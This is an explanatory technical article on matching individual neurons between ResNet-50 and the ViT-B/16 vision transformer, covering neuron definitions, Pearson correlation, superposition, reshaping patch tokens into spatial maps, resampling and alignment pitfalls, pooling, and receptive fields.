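# Comparing individual neurons in vision transformers and convolutional networks

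## Neurons in convolutional networks and vision transformers

Computer vision relies mainly on two kinds of neural network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, much as a language model processes words. Both can learn to sort photographs into the same thousand categories, and both contain thousands of neurons, units whose output depends on what is in the image. Some neurons respond to something a person can name, such as a curve or a dog's head. Comparing individual neurons across the two kinds of network requires a way to tell whether a neuron in a ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network, has a counterpart in a vision transformer.

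A counterpart would be a neuron that responds to the same property of the same images. Researchers call such a property a feature, whether one neuron represents it or many do. If counterparts were common, that would suggest that the photographs and the task determine much of what a network learns, whatever its design. If they were rare, that could mean either that the networks respond to different features or that they spread the same features over their neurons in different ways.

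An early comparison of the two architectures, by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), examined whole layers rather than single neurons because of this spreading. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers agree on which images resemble one another. By that measure, the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's last layers were less similar to anything in the ResNet. CKA cannot match individual neurons across the two networks, because reordering or rotating the neurons within a layer doesn't change the score. Matching them requires a definition of a neuron that fits both architectures.

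### Channels and activation maps

A convolutional layer has a set of filters. Each is a small block of weights, often three positions high and three wide, with a weight for every value the layer receives at those positions. The network places the filter over one part of the input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds the products to get one number. It then moves the filter across the input, repeating the calculation with the same weights. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. The network usually passes every number through a nonlinearity, a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting grid is the channel's activation map for that image.

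A channel counts as one neuron even though it may produce thousands of values for a single image, because the same weights produce them all. Each value is the same detector's response at a different place in the image.

ResNet-50 is the fifty-layer version of the design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. It takes a square image 224 pixels wide and works through it in four stages. The maps shrink from stage to stage while the channels multiply:

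| Stage | Size of activation map | Values per map | Pixels from one position to the next | Channels at a block's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 4 | 256 |
| Second | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 | 512 |
| Third | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Fourth | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 | 2,048 |

A neuron in the first stage can therefore locate its feature much more precisely than a neuron in the fourth. Each stage has several blocks, for a total of sixteen across the network. A block computes a correction F(x) to its input x, adds the two channel by channel, and applies ReLU to the sum, so its output is y = ReLU(F(x) + x). Counting only block outputs, ResNet-50 has 15,104 channels that could be included in a comparison.

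### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Its ViT-B/16 model is the "Base" size and uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel image is divided into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector. This vector also has 768 coordinates, but the match is a coincidence of the Base size; the "Large" model uses vectors of 1,024. The vector that represents a patch is called a patch token.

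The model also puts a class token at the front of the list, a learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image. The classifier takes its input from this token alone. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, describe how the class token accumulates information about the whole image as it moves through the network. Some later models add register tokens, which are also learned vectors with no place in the image. Class and register tokens are together called prefix tokens. They need separate treatment because no position on a convolutional map corresponds to them. Class tokens and patch tokens also differ in their statistics, as Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prisma*.

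With the class token in place, ViT-B/16 has 197 vectors. It adds a learned position embedding to each of them, a vector specific to that place in the list, and sends them through twelve blocks. A block has two steps:

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z

z″ = FeedForward(LN(z′)) + z′

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before each step. Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information, in any direction and over any distance. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token in the list, then adds in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. Each attention layer has several parallel units, called heads. Raghu and colleagues found that even in the lowest layers of a vision transformer, some heads draw on nearby patches while others draw on patches far across the image. In a ResNet, the region of the image that influences a given position grows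 only gradually with depth.

Both steps add their results to the residual stream, a running sum that holds one vector of 768 coordinates for each token. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

The second step of the block, the feed-forward layer (also known as the MLP), works on one token at a time. It widens the token's 768 coordinates to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity, and narrows the result back to 768. If h is the vector that enters the layer for one token, the widened vector is

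m = φ(W_in h + b_in)

where W_in is a learned table of weights with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, b_in is a list of 3,072 learned constants, and φ is the nonlinearity. A neuron is one coordinate of m. Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron: the neuron's value for a token is the sum of the token's coordinates weighted by that row, plus a constant, passed through φ. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use this definition when they look for neurons that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta Neurons. All the models in their study are transformers. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 such neurons in each of twelve blocks, 36,864 altogether, and each of them yields 197 values for an image, 196 of which belong to patches.

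An MLP neuron in a vision transformer is similar to a convolutional channel. Applying a row of W_in to every patch token is the same arithmetic as applying a 1×1 convolutional filter, which ResNet-50 uses in every block. In both cases, the same set of weights produces one value at each position.

Convolutional networks and transformers arrange those values differently. A convolutional layer stores its output as a grid, and a filter three positions wide takes its inputs from neighbours on that grid. A transformer stores its tokens as a list. Each row of the image holds 14 patches, so patch 15 comes from directly beneath patch 1, but nothing in the feed-forward layer's arithmetic depends on this. A transformer neuron has no spatial layout in the sense that shuffling the tokens before they enter the layer shuffles the output vectors in the same way without changing them.

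A neuron's values in a vision transformer can still contain information about position, which comes from the position embeddings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that at the start of training these embeddings hold no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, so the model has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. Because the order of the patches is fixed, a researcher can also arrange a neuron's 196 patch values by their positions in the image to make a 14 by 14 map, the same size as in ResNet-50's third stage.

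### Why the values after the nonlinearity

A researcher could also take values from the residual stream, which is easier to access and has fewer coordinates. The feed-forward layer's hidden values are preferable because φ acts on each coordinate separately, which ties the computation to those particular coordinates.

Applying ReLU before a rotation can give a different result from applying it afterwards. For example, ReLU turns the coordinates (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Replacing a ReLU layer's axes with rotated ones would therefore change the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the original axes of such a layer a privileged basis and typically reserves the word "neuron" for them.

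The transformer's residual stream has no such nonlinearity. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that one could rotate every vector in the stream, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to compensate, and obtain a model that behaves identically. What had been coordinate 12 would now be a blend of many coordinates. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 12 responds to. ResNets also add their results to a running total, but, as the same paper observes, they apply a ReLU after the addition. A ResNet's block outputs therefore qualify as neurons, while the sums between a vision transformer's layers do not.

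This argument covers only the architecture, and training can still make some residual coordinates special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread across many coordinates. The extremes disappeared when the same vectors were randomly rotated. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and provisionally attributed the extremes to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Models trained with a rotated stream performed essentially as well as the original, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training. The study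 tested only language models. In a vision transformer, there is much less reason to expect individual meaning from residual coordinates than from feed-forward neurons, but some coordinates may still have it.

A neuron's value could also be taken just before the activation function φ, but this would include differences that ReLU erases, such as that between −1 and −5, which later layers never receive. Two neurons that agree wherever they are active could therefore look different before ReLU because of variation that has no effect downstream. Vision transformers mostly use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and never goes below about −0.17. Values after ReLU and GELU differ somewhat, but both mainly reflect when and how strongly a neuron is active.

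### Pearson correlation

Two networks share no unit of measurement. A value of 4 may be ordinary in one and enormous in the other, so a comparison has to look at the pattern of highs and lows. The usual tool is the Pearson correlation. For two neurons u and v with values at the same N places, it is

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σ ((u_i − μ_u) / σ_u) × ((v_i − μ_v) / σ_v)

where μ is a neuron's average and σ its standard deviation, the typical distance of its values from that average. Dravid and colleagues apply this formula over all the matching positions in all their images.

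Suppose the image has only four positions. A ResNet channel has the values 0, 0, 4, 4, and a transformer neuron has 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5. Their averages are 2 and 0.2. Subtracting each average from its values leaves −2, −2, 2, 2 for the channel and −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 for the transformer neuron. Multiplying these differences at each position gives 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3. The standard deviations are 2 and about 0.187, and dividing 0.3 by their product gives a correlation of about 0.80. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 for patterns that rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 for patterns with no linear relation.

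The channel's values are many times larger than the transformer neuron's, but this does not affect the score. The order of the values does. Reversing the transformer neuron's four values to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 changes the correlation to −0.80, so two maps can be compared only when their values are paired by location. Strong responses also dominate the score, with the last position alone supplying half of the total in this example. If a neuron is inactive nearly everywhere, a few positions can determine its score.

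Between the 15,104 block-output channels of ResNet-50 and the 36,864 neurons of ViT-B/16 there are about 557 million pairs to score in this way.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A correlation treats each neuron as if it represented a single feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, as the toy-model paper stresses.

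One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. One can give each colour a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Measuring how far the combined vector extends along a colour's direction, then applying ReLU, gives the amount of that colour present. If only red is present, the measurements are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the −0.5s into zeros, so the result is exactly right. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5, half the correct value. Sharing therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together.

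Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn through training to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, it stored additional ones, with some interference between them. The researchers described the connection between these results and real networks as very unclear.

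Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons, but the LessWrong essay describes ways polysemanticity can arise without it. A network may have enough neurons to give each feature its own and still represent features along directions that span several neurons. Some computations may also require neurons that mix inputs. For example, a small network can approximate the product of x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y, and its neurons will then respond to both inputs even though only two quantities are involved. The essay still holds that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see.

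When searching for counterpart neurons, it matters more that neurons mix features than why they do. For example, if a ResNet and a vision transformer both represent fur, wheels and lettering, one ResNet neuron might respond to fur and wheels, and one transformer neuron to fur and lettering. If the three features occur independently and contribute equally, the correlation between these neurons is only 0.5, even though both networks represent fur. Dravid and colleagues use the same reasoning in their theory of recurring neurons. They argue that a neuron dominated by a single shared feature should reappear in other networks, while mixtures will tend to be specific to the network that formed them. They developed the theory for transformers, but this part of the argument does not depend on the architecture. A neuron without a close match is therefore weak evidence that the other network lacks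 the feature.

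## Turning patch activations into a spatial map

Correlating a transformer neuron with a ResNet channel requires values from both networks at the same places in the same images. The channel's values already form a grid, but the neuron's are a list of 197 numbers, so a researcher has to put the patch values back in their places and then match the resolutions of the two grids if they differ. Dravid and colleagues describe these steps in an appendix. They compared transformers only with transformers, but the steps are the same when the other network is a ResNet.

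### The procedure

For one block of ViT-B/16 and a batch of n images, each 224 pixels wide, the steps are:

1. Run the images through the model and record the feed-forward layer's values just after the nonlinearity. The result is an array of n × 197 × 3,072 (images, tokens, neurons).
2. Drop the class token and any register tokens, which leaves n × 196 × 3,072.
3. Split the token axis into rows and columns. Counting everything from zero, patch k goes to row ⌊k/14⌋ (k divided by 14, rounded down) and column k mod 14 (the remainder). The array is now n × 14 × 14 × 3,072.
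4. Move the neuron axis forward to get n × 3,072 × 14 × 14, or 3,072 maps for each image. ResNet-50's third stage has the same layout, with 1,024 maps in place of 3,072.
5. If the other network's maps have a different size, resample to a common grid of H × W positions.
6. Flatten each neuron's maps into one list of n × H × W values, in the same order for both networks, and compute the Pearson correlation.

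Patch 30, for example, goes to row 2, column 2, because 30 = 2 × 14 + 2. This order, left to right along each row and then down to the next, is called row-major or raster order.

Folding all 197 tokens into a 14 × 14 grid causes an error because the grid has only 196 cells. Some other mistakes produce a wrong map without an error message. If the class token is at the front and a researcher keeps the first 196 tokens, the class token lands in the top left corner and every patch value moves one place to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the start of the next row. Step 4 can go wrong in a similar way. Folding the 196 × 3,072 array straight into 3,072 × 14 × 14 gives the right shape, but the first "map" then holds the values of 196 different neurons at a single patch. The code for RADIO, a vision transformer from Nvidia, avoids this by folding the tokens into rows and columns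 before reordering the axes, as Hugging Face's *Remove dtype casts* records. A researcher can test the folding by replacing a neuron's patch values with the numbers 0 to 195 and checking that the top row of the map contains 0 to 13 in order.

Storage is a practical obstacle. Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 images for their vision models. On that many images, the 36,864 neurons of ViT-B/16 produce about 361 billion patch values, or roughly 0.7 terabytes at two bytes each. These values don't all have to be stored, because a correlation depends only on the totals of u, v, u², v² and u × v over all positions, which a program can update batch by batch.

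Researchers also use the reshaping step beyond matching neurons. *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (2021) used it for tasks that need an output at every pixel, placing each token at its original patch's position so that convolutional layers could process the result. The paper tested three ways of handling the class token: ignoring it, adding it to every patch token, or joining it to every patch token and passing the pair through another learned layer. The implementation in MMSegmentation, a popular software library, ignores the class token by default, according to *Source code for mmseg.models.decode_heads.dpt_head*.

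Ignoring the class token is the only one of these options that doesn't distort the comparison between neurons. Adding its value would shift a neuron's whole map up or down by a different amount for each image, and these shifts would affect the correlation. A learned layer would mix the activations of different neurons, so its output would no longer represent a single neuron.

An earlier paper led by Dravid, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), did compare ResNets with vision transformers, among other models. Its method section describes enlarging the smaller of two maps by interpolation, but not how transformer tokens were turned into a map. The paper matched values taken after ReLU or GELU, which suggests that in a standard vision transformer these were the feed-forward layer's hidden neurons. The project page links to the code, where the remaining details can be checked.

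### Why the reshape is exact

Folding a list into a grid might look like forcing a transformer into a convolutional mould. For the feed-forward layer it involves no approximation, because the layer already is a small convolutional network. In full, the layer computes

FeedForward(h) = W_out φ(W_in h + b_in) + b_out

for each token vector h, where W_out is a table of 768 rows and 3,072 columns that narrows the hidden values back to the width of the residual stream, and b_out is a list of 768 constants.

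Now arrange the 196 patch vectors entering the layer on a grid X, so that X[d, p, q] is coordinate d of the token at row p and column q. A 1 × 1 convolution with weights W and constants b computes

Y[c, p, q] = b[c] + Σ_d W[c, d] × X[d, p, q]

The sum runs only over the coordinates at one position. With W = W_in and b = b_in, Y[c, p, q] equals the number that the feed-forward layer computes for neuron c at patch k = 14p + q. The nonlinearity φ acts on each number separately, so it gives the same results on a grid as on a list. A second 1 × 1 convolution, with the weights W_out, then produces the layer's output. The feed-forward layer is therefore equivalent to two 1 × 1 convolutions, with 3,072 and 768 filters respectively, and a nonlinearity between them. Each convolution has 2,359,296 weights, all taken unchanged from the feed-forward layer.

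For example, suppose an image has four patches in a 2 × 2 grid, with token vectors (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 1), listed row by row. A neuron with weights (1, −1), no bias and a ReLU nonlinearity, applied to each token separately, outputs 1, 0, 2 and 0. As a convolution, the same neuron takes two grids as input. The grid of first coordinates has 1, 0 in the top row and 3, 1 in the bottom row, and the grid of second coordinates has 0, 2 in the top row and 1, 1 in the bottom row. Subtracting the second grid from the first and applying ReLU gives a grid with 1, 0 in the top row and 2, 0 in the bottom row, which are the same four values arranged by patch position.

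A transformer neuron's map is thus an ordinary activation map of a convolutional channel. The resemblance is limited to the feed-forward layer, because attention weights change from one image to the next, unlike a convolutional filter's weights.

Since the feed-forward layer cannot move information between positions, any spatial pattern in a neuron's activation map must already exist in the tokens that enter the layer. *From RGB Generation to Dense Field Readout* (2026) likewise observes that when a model uses a single linear map to turn each token into a small square of output pixels, the spatial structure of the output comes from the tokens, not the linear map. The algebra does not determine whether a token deep in the network still describes the patch it started from.

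### Bringing two maps to a common grid

ViT-B/16 and the third stage of ResNet-50 both have 14 × 14 maps, so they need no resampling. The other stages do. *Rosetta Neurons* and Dravid and colleagues both enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 this rule has the following effect:

| ResNet-50 stage | ResNet map | Common grid | Enlarged map | Its values before and after |
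|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 × 56 | 56 × 56 | Transformer's | 196 → 3,136 |
| Second | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | Transformer's | 196 → 784 |
| Third | 14 × 14 | 14 × 14 | Neither | 196 |
| Fourth | 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 | ResNet's | 49 → 196 |

Both papers use bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values by drawing straight lines between old ones, first along one axis and then along the other. For example, enlarging the row 0, 1 to four values gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. If each old cell is one unit wide, the old values sit at the cell centres, 0.5 and 1.5, and the new cells, which are half as wide, have centres at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The position 0.75 is a quarter of the way from the first old centre to the second, so its value is 0.25. The position 1.25 is three quarters of the way along, so its value is 0.75. The outer two positions have an old centre on only one side and copy its value.

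Software also offers a convention that pins the first and last values to the ends of the row, giving 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. The cell-centre version suits patches better because each value stands for a whole square of the image, not a point on its edge. Lightly's tutorial *Visualizing ViT Patch Features with PCA* also uses the cell-centre version to enlarge a grid of patch features to the size of the photograph. Both networks' maps should use the same convention, or their values will differ increasingly towards the edges.

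#### What enlargement does to a correlation

When a 7 × 7 map doubles in width and height, each new value away from the border is a weighted average of four old ones, with weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The enlarged map has 196 values but still only 49 measurements, since all 196 are computed from the original 49.

This matters for judging how surprising a correlation is. Two unrelated lists of N independent values typically have a chance correlation of around 1/√N, which is 0.07 for 196 values and 0.14 for 49. If the transformer neuron also responds in blobs about as wide as a ResNet cell, as it might if it followed large objects, chance correlations in a single image will be close to 0.14. A researcher who treats the 196 values as independent will expect half that. Even the original 49 values are rarely independent, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to show the same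 thing.

Enlargement can also lower the score of a good match. For example, a fourth-stage ResNet channel might be active in a single cell away from the border, with a value of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. That cell corresponds to a block of four transformer patches. After enlargement, the channel's response spreads over a 4 × 4 area, with 0.5625 at the four central positions and smaller values around them. A transformer neuron active on exactly those four patches has a correlation of 0.90 with the enlarged map, while one active on only one of the four has a correlation of 0.45. Both neurons match the channel as closely as the resolution of a 7 × 7 map allows.

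The alternative is to shrink the finer map. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of the transformer's map gives a 7 × 7 map, and both neurons in the example then correlate with the channel at exactly 1. However, shrinking erases the difference between them, and it would also treat a neuron active on the top left patch of a block as identical to one active on the bottom right patch. Enlarging the coarser map avoids this problem but penalises the coarser network for detail it cannot represent. Computing both scores would show whether a weak match between a fourth-stage channel and a transformer neuron results from the difference in resolution.

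Shrinking a map with ordinary bilinear interpolation can discard some of its values. From 28 × 28 to 14 × 14, the interpolation averages each 2 × 2 block, so it uses every value. But from 56 × 56 to 14 × 14, it uses only the middle four values of each 4 × 4 block, so a small, strong response near the edge of a block can vanish. Averaging the whole block avoids this problem.

Always using the larger grid also means that when a transformer neuron's candidate partners come from all four ResNet stages, some correlations are computed on 56 × 56 maps and others on 14 × 14 maps. A first-stage channel is compared with a smoothed version of the transformer's map, while a third-stage channel is compared with the original. Ranking the candidates by score therefore reflects differences between grids as well as differences between neurons. Resizing every ResNet channel to 14 × 14 would put all the scores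 on the same grid and leave the transformer's map unchanged, but it would lose fine detail from the early ResNet stages.

### Lining up the positions

Even maps from two transformers may need resampling, for instance because the models use different patch sizes. *FeatSharp* (2025) lists encoders in current use with 14-pixel patches, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, and others with 16-pixel patches, including SAM and RADIO. On a 224-pixel image, 14-pixel patches give a 16 × 16 grid, while the 16-pixel patches of ViT-B/16 give a 14 × 14 grid. In several of the model pairs in Dravid and colleagues' vision experiments, the model that generates images uses 16-pixel patches and the one that recognises them uses 14-pixel patches. Two maps of the same size may still refer to different parts of the image.

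Interpolation from 14 × 14 to 16 × 16 blurs the map slightly. A researcher could avoid this by giving the model with 14-pixel patches an image 196 pixels wide, which also yields a 14 × 14 grid, with each patch covering the same fraction of the picture as its counterpart in the other model. But this changes the model's input, and if the model learned position embeddings for one grid size, the researcher has to interpolate those instead. *FeatSharp* interpolated position embeddings for models that do not natively support other resolutions, and cautioned that their features at a new resolution are a meaningful reference only if the model responds to a resized image much as it did to the original.

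*FeatSharp* also belongs to a line of work on learned methods that enlarge feature maps more sharply than interpolation does. These methods are risky for matching neurons because some of them use the photograph as a guide to where edges should fall. If both networks' maps are enlarged this way, they could agree because both follow the outlines in the photograph, even if the two neurons responded to different things.

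Cropping causes larger errors. A common procedure for testing image classifiers scales the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 × 224. If one network receives the full 256 × 256 image and the other receives the crop, the left edge of the second map lies 16 pixels further into the picture than that of the first. The two maps align at the centre but are misaligned by a whole patch at the edges. Interpolating one map to the size of the other does not correct this.

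The problem can easily happen when one of the models generates images. In *Rosetta Neurons*, the generators produced images 256 or 512 pixels wide, and the recognition models worked at 224 pixels. Scaling the entire image down to 224 keeps every feature at the same relative position, but cropping does not. When both networks are recognition models, the simplest safeguard is to crop each photograph once, give both networks the same crop, and use each model's own settings only to scale the colour values. Random flips and crops, which are standard during training, have to be turned off.

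The ResNet itself adds a smaller offset. In the usual implementation, its first layer has filters seven pixels wide, moves them two pixels at a time, and pads the left and top edges with three zeros, so the filters are centred on pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. The later layers that reduce the resolution follow the same pattern, so position i along a row of a third-stage map is centred on pixel 16i. A transformer's patch i is centred on 16i + 7.5, so the two 14 × 14 grids are out of step by nearly half a patch, both horizontally and vertically. In the fourth stage, a cell's actual centre is 15.5 pixels from its nominal one. The offset hardly matters for a neuron that responds to large objects, since each deep ResNet position draws on a region far wider than a patch. It could lower the correlation for a neuron that responds to thin edges, and shifting one map by half a cell during resampling would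 compensate.

### Windows and merged patches

The formula for placing patch k assumes that the model keeps one token per patch throughout, in raster order. This isn't true of some vision transformers, such as Swin, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. Swin starts with patches four pixels wide and merges each 2 × 2 group of neighbours into one token at three points in the network, and it has no class token. On a 224-pixel image, its grids are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide, the same sizes as in ResNet-50. Each Swin stage can therefore be compared with the ResNet stage of the same size without resampling, provided that step 3 of the procedure uses the right width for the stage.

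Swin also restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 tokens, and its code regroups the tokens by window. In every second block, it first shifts the grid by three positions so that the windows cross the previous boundaries. The standard code undoes both changes before the feed-forward layer, so values recorded there are in raster order, but values recorded inside the attention step are still grouped by window. On a 14 × 14 grid, the first 49 of these values come from the top left quarter of the image, and the ordinary fold would spread them across the top three and a half rows.

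A spatial map is harder to build when a vision transformer combines similar tokens to run faster, because the remaining tokens no longer correspond to squares of the image. *Expediting Large-Scale Vision Transformer for Dense Prediction without Fine-tuning* (2022) adds a layer that clusters the tokens partway through the network and a later layer that restores the original number. In *Token Transforming* (2025), each original token takes its final value from the combined token it most resembled. *MPM* (2026) records which tokens it merged, copies each merged token back to all its original positions, and then reshapes the list into a grid in raster order.

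A neuron's map from the compressed part of such a network would need the same kind of restoration, which would repeat some values. If ten patches of sky have merged into one token, the neuron has one response to all ten, and the map shows it ten times. Like an enlarged 7 × 7 map, the restored map has more positions than measurements. All three methods modify an existing vision transformer, so a researcher comparing neurons can usually switch the compression off.

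### Pooling and other ways to avoid a map

A researcher can avoid the alignment problem by reducing each neuron's activations to one number per image, called a pooled response. This is usually the average or maximum over positions. Both fit how networks summarise images. For example, ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final maps before classifying, and the classifier in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) receives a vision transformer's class token joined to the average of its patch tokens. Pooling also cuts the data by a factor of 196 and works even when crops, patch sizes and grids differ.

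Pooling a neuron's values over an image discards their location. Consider two images with two positions each, and list a neuron's values for the first image followed by those for the second. Neuron A has the values (1, 0, 0, 0), and neuron B has (0, 1, 0, 0). Both are active only in the first image, but A responds on the left and B on the right. For both neurons, the average responses to the two images are 0.5 and 0, and the maximum responses are 1 and 0, so the correlation between A and B is 1 with either kind of pooling.

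Comparing the maps gives a different result. Each neuron has a mean of 1/4 over the four positions. The product of A and B is 0 at every position, so their covariance is 0 − 1/4 × 1/4 = −1/16. Each neuron has a variance of 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so the correlation is (−1/16) / (3/16) = −1/3.

In a photograph of a dog, neuron A might respond to the head and neuron B to the tail. If the images all showed whole dogs, the two neurons would look like perfect counterparts after pooling, because heads and tails would appear together. A correlation between spatial maps is much stronger evidence that two neurons respond to the same thing than a pooled correlation, because it requires them to be active in the same places as well as in the same images.

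Pooling can also hide a neuron's behaviour completely. Suppose a neuron responds to the horizon, and every image in the set has one. Its maximum activation might be nearly constant across the images, even though the active region of its map moves with the horizon. With so little variation, the maxima can't be usefully correlated with another neuron's, but the maps could still reveal a close match.

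The average and the maximum both discard location, but each also loses other information. Across 196 patches, a neuron with a value of 196 at one patch and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a neuron with a value of 1 at every patch. The maximum separates these two neurons, but it cannot distinguish a feature that fills the image from one that occupies a single patch, and one outlier can determine it.

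Using only the neuron's value at the class token also gives one number per image. This value measures the neuron's response to the model's running summary of the image, and does not summarize its responses to the patches. A neuron may be active at many patches but inactive at the class token, or the reverse. ResNets have no class token, so the researcher would have to correlate this value with a pooled channel activation. A low correlation could then simply reflect the different ways the two numbers summarize the image.

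The opposite approach keeps every position and treats each one as a separate unit. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) did this for a vision transformer. It counted each pair of a token and a coordinate as a unit, which gave up to 197 × 768 = 151,296 candidates, and kept 2,000 of them. In the feed-forward layer of one ViT-B/16 block, this approach would give 197 × 3,072 = 605,184 units.

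This preserves location in one sense, since every unit belongs to a fixed place, but it ignores the fact that a neuron uses the same weights at every patch. A neuron that detects wheels becomes 196 separate wheel detectors, each responding only to a wheel at its own patch. Each unit also has only one value per image, so a feature that seldom appears near the corners leaves the corner units with almost no data. The method by itself also doesn't require matched units to occupy the same place. In the example with two images, A's left-hand unit and B's right-hand unit both have the values 1 and 0, so their correlation is 1, which gives the same mistaken match as pooling.

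## Whether a transformer neuron's map shows where a feature is

Arranging a neuron's patch values in a grid puts each value at its patch's position in the image. The map shows where a feature is only if each token still represents its own patch. By the eighth block of ViT-B/16, a token has been through eight attention steps, any of which could have added information from the opposite corner of the image.

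In a convolutional network, filters have a limited size, so a neuron's value at one position depends only on a bounded region of the image, its receptive field. In the usual implementation of ResNet-50, this region is 35 pixels wide at the end of the first stage and 91 at the end of the second. At the end of the third it is 267 pixels wide, wider than a 224-pixel image, so a position near the centre can depend on every pixel. Deep in the network, a ResNet map also shows location only to the extent that nearby pixels affect a value more than distant ones do.

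A vision transformer has no such bound, even in its first block. But attention adds to a token's vector in the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information from the token's own patch can remain. How much remains depends on training, and only measurements can show it.

### Similarity between tokens and patches

In 2021, Raghu and colleagues measured how closely a token in the final block resembles each part of the image, mostly using models trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Across many images, they computed the CKA between the vector at one token position and the pixels at one patch location. Repeating this for every patch location gives a heat map of the similarity. For a ResNet, which has no tokens, they used the values of all the channels at one position instead.

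In vision transformers trained with a class token, interior tokens were most similar to their own image patches, while tokens at the edge were also similar to patches elsewhere along the edge. Position embeddings alone cannot explain this match, because they are the same for every image and CKA subtracts whatever is constant across images. The ResNet's final block was far less localised, with each position about equally similar to a broad area of the image. Earlier ResNet layers were more localised than the final block, but less so than the transformers.

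The result depended on how the transformer classified images. Raghu and colleagues also trained a version with no class token, which averages its final patch tokens much as a ResNet averages its final maps. Its tokens were much less localised. They then trained linear classifiers on single tokens, using ten images per ImageNet category. Classifiers trained on individual patch tokens did poorly in the class-token model, but in the averaging model, one token from the last layer worked about as well as all of them pooled. A plausible reason is that averaging uses every patch token directly in the classification, so training pushes category information into all of them. The class-token model is therefore better for matching neurons by location, even though averaging makes a transformer more like a ResNet.

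These results are about whole tokens, and a token can resemble its patch even when some of the 3,072 neurons that take it as input respond to information from elsewhere in the image. Similarity to raw pixels is also a better test of whether a token retains colour and brightness than of whether it represents the right object.

### Receptive fields in practice

A more direct approach is to measure how much each pixel influences a layer. Raghu and colleagues took the output at the centre of a layer, computed how much it would change with a small change to each input pixel, and averaged the results over all channels and 32 images. The transformers' receptive fields were larger than the ResNet's in the early layers and became much more global about halfway through, but the centre patch still strongly influenced the output.

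The residual stream accounts for much of that influence. Before being added to the stream, the output of the later attention steps depended much less on the centre patch, while the output of the feed-forward layers had receptive fields similar to those of the stream. The feed-forward measurement is the closest to the hidden neurons, because the layer's output is a weighted sum of their values. It suggests that their maps carry location on average, although an average over channels could hide a minority of neurons that behave differently.

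Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, reduced each receptive field to one number so that they could compare networks:

size = (1 / M_max) ∫₀ᴿ r E_r[M] dr

M is the map of each pixel's influence, M_max is its largest value, and E_r[M] is the average influence at distance r from the centre. The factor r accounts for the larger number of pixels at greater distances. The researchers compared ResNet-50 and VGG, an older convolutional network, with a vision transformer trained on labels and with DINO, which is trained without them. In the untrained transformer, attention was spread almost evenly across the image, except for the central patches. Training made attention much more local, and the trained transformers' receptive fields then grew with depth roughly as the convolutional networks' did.

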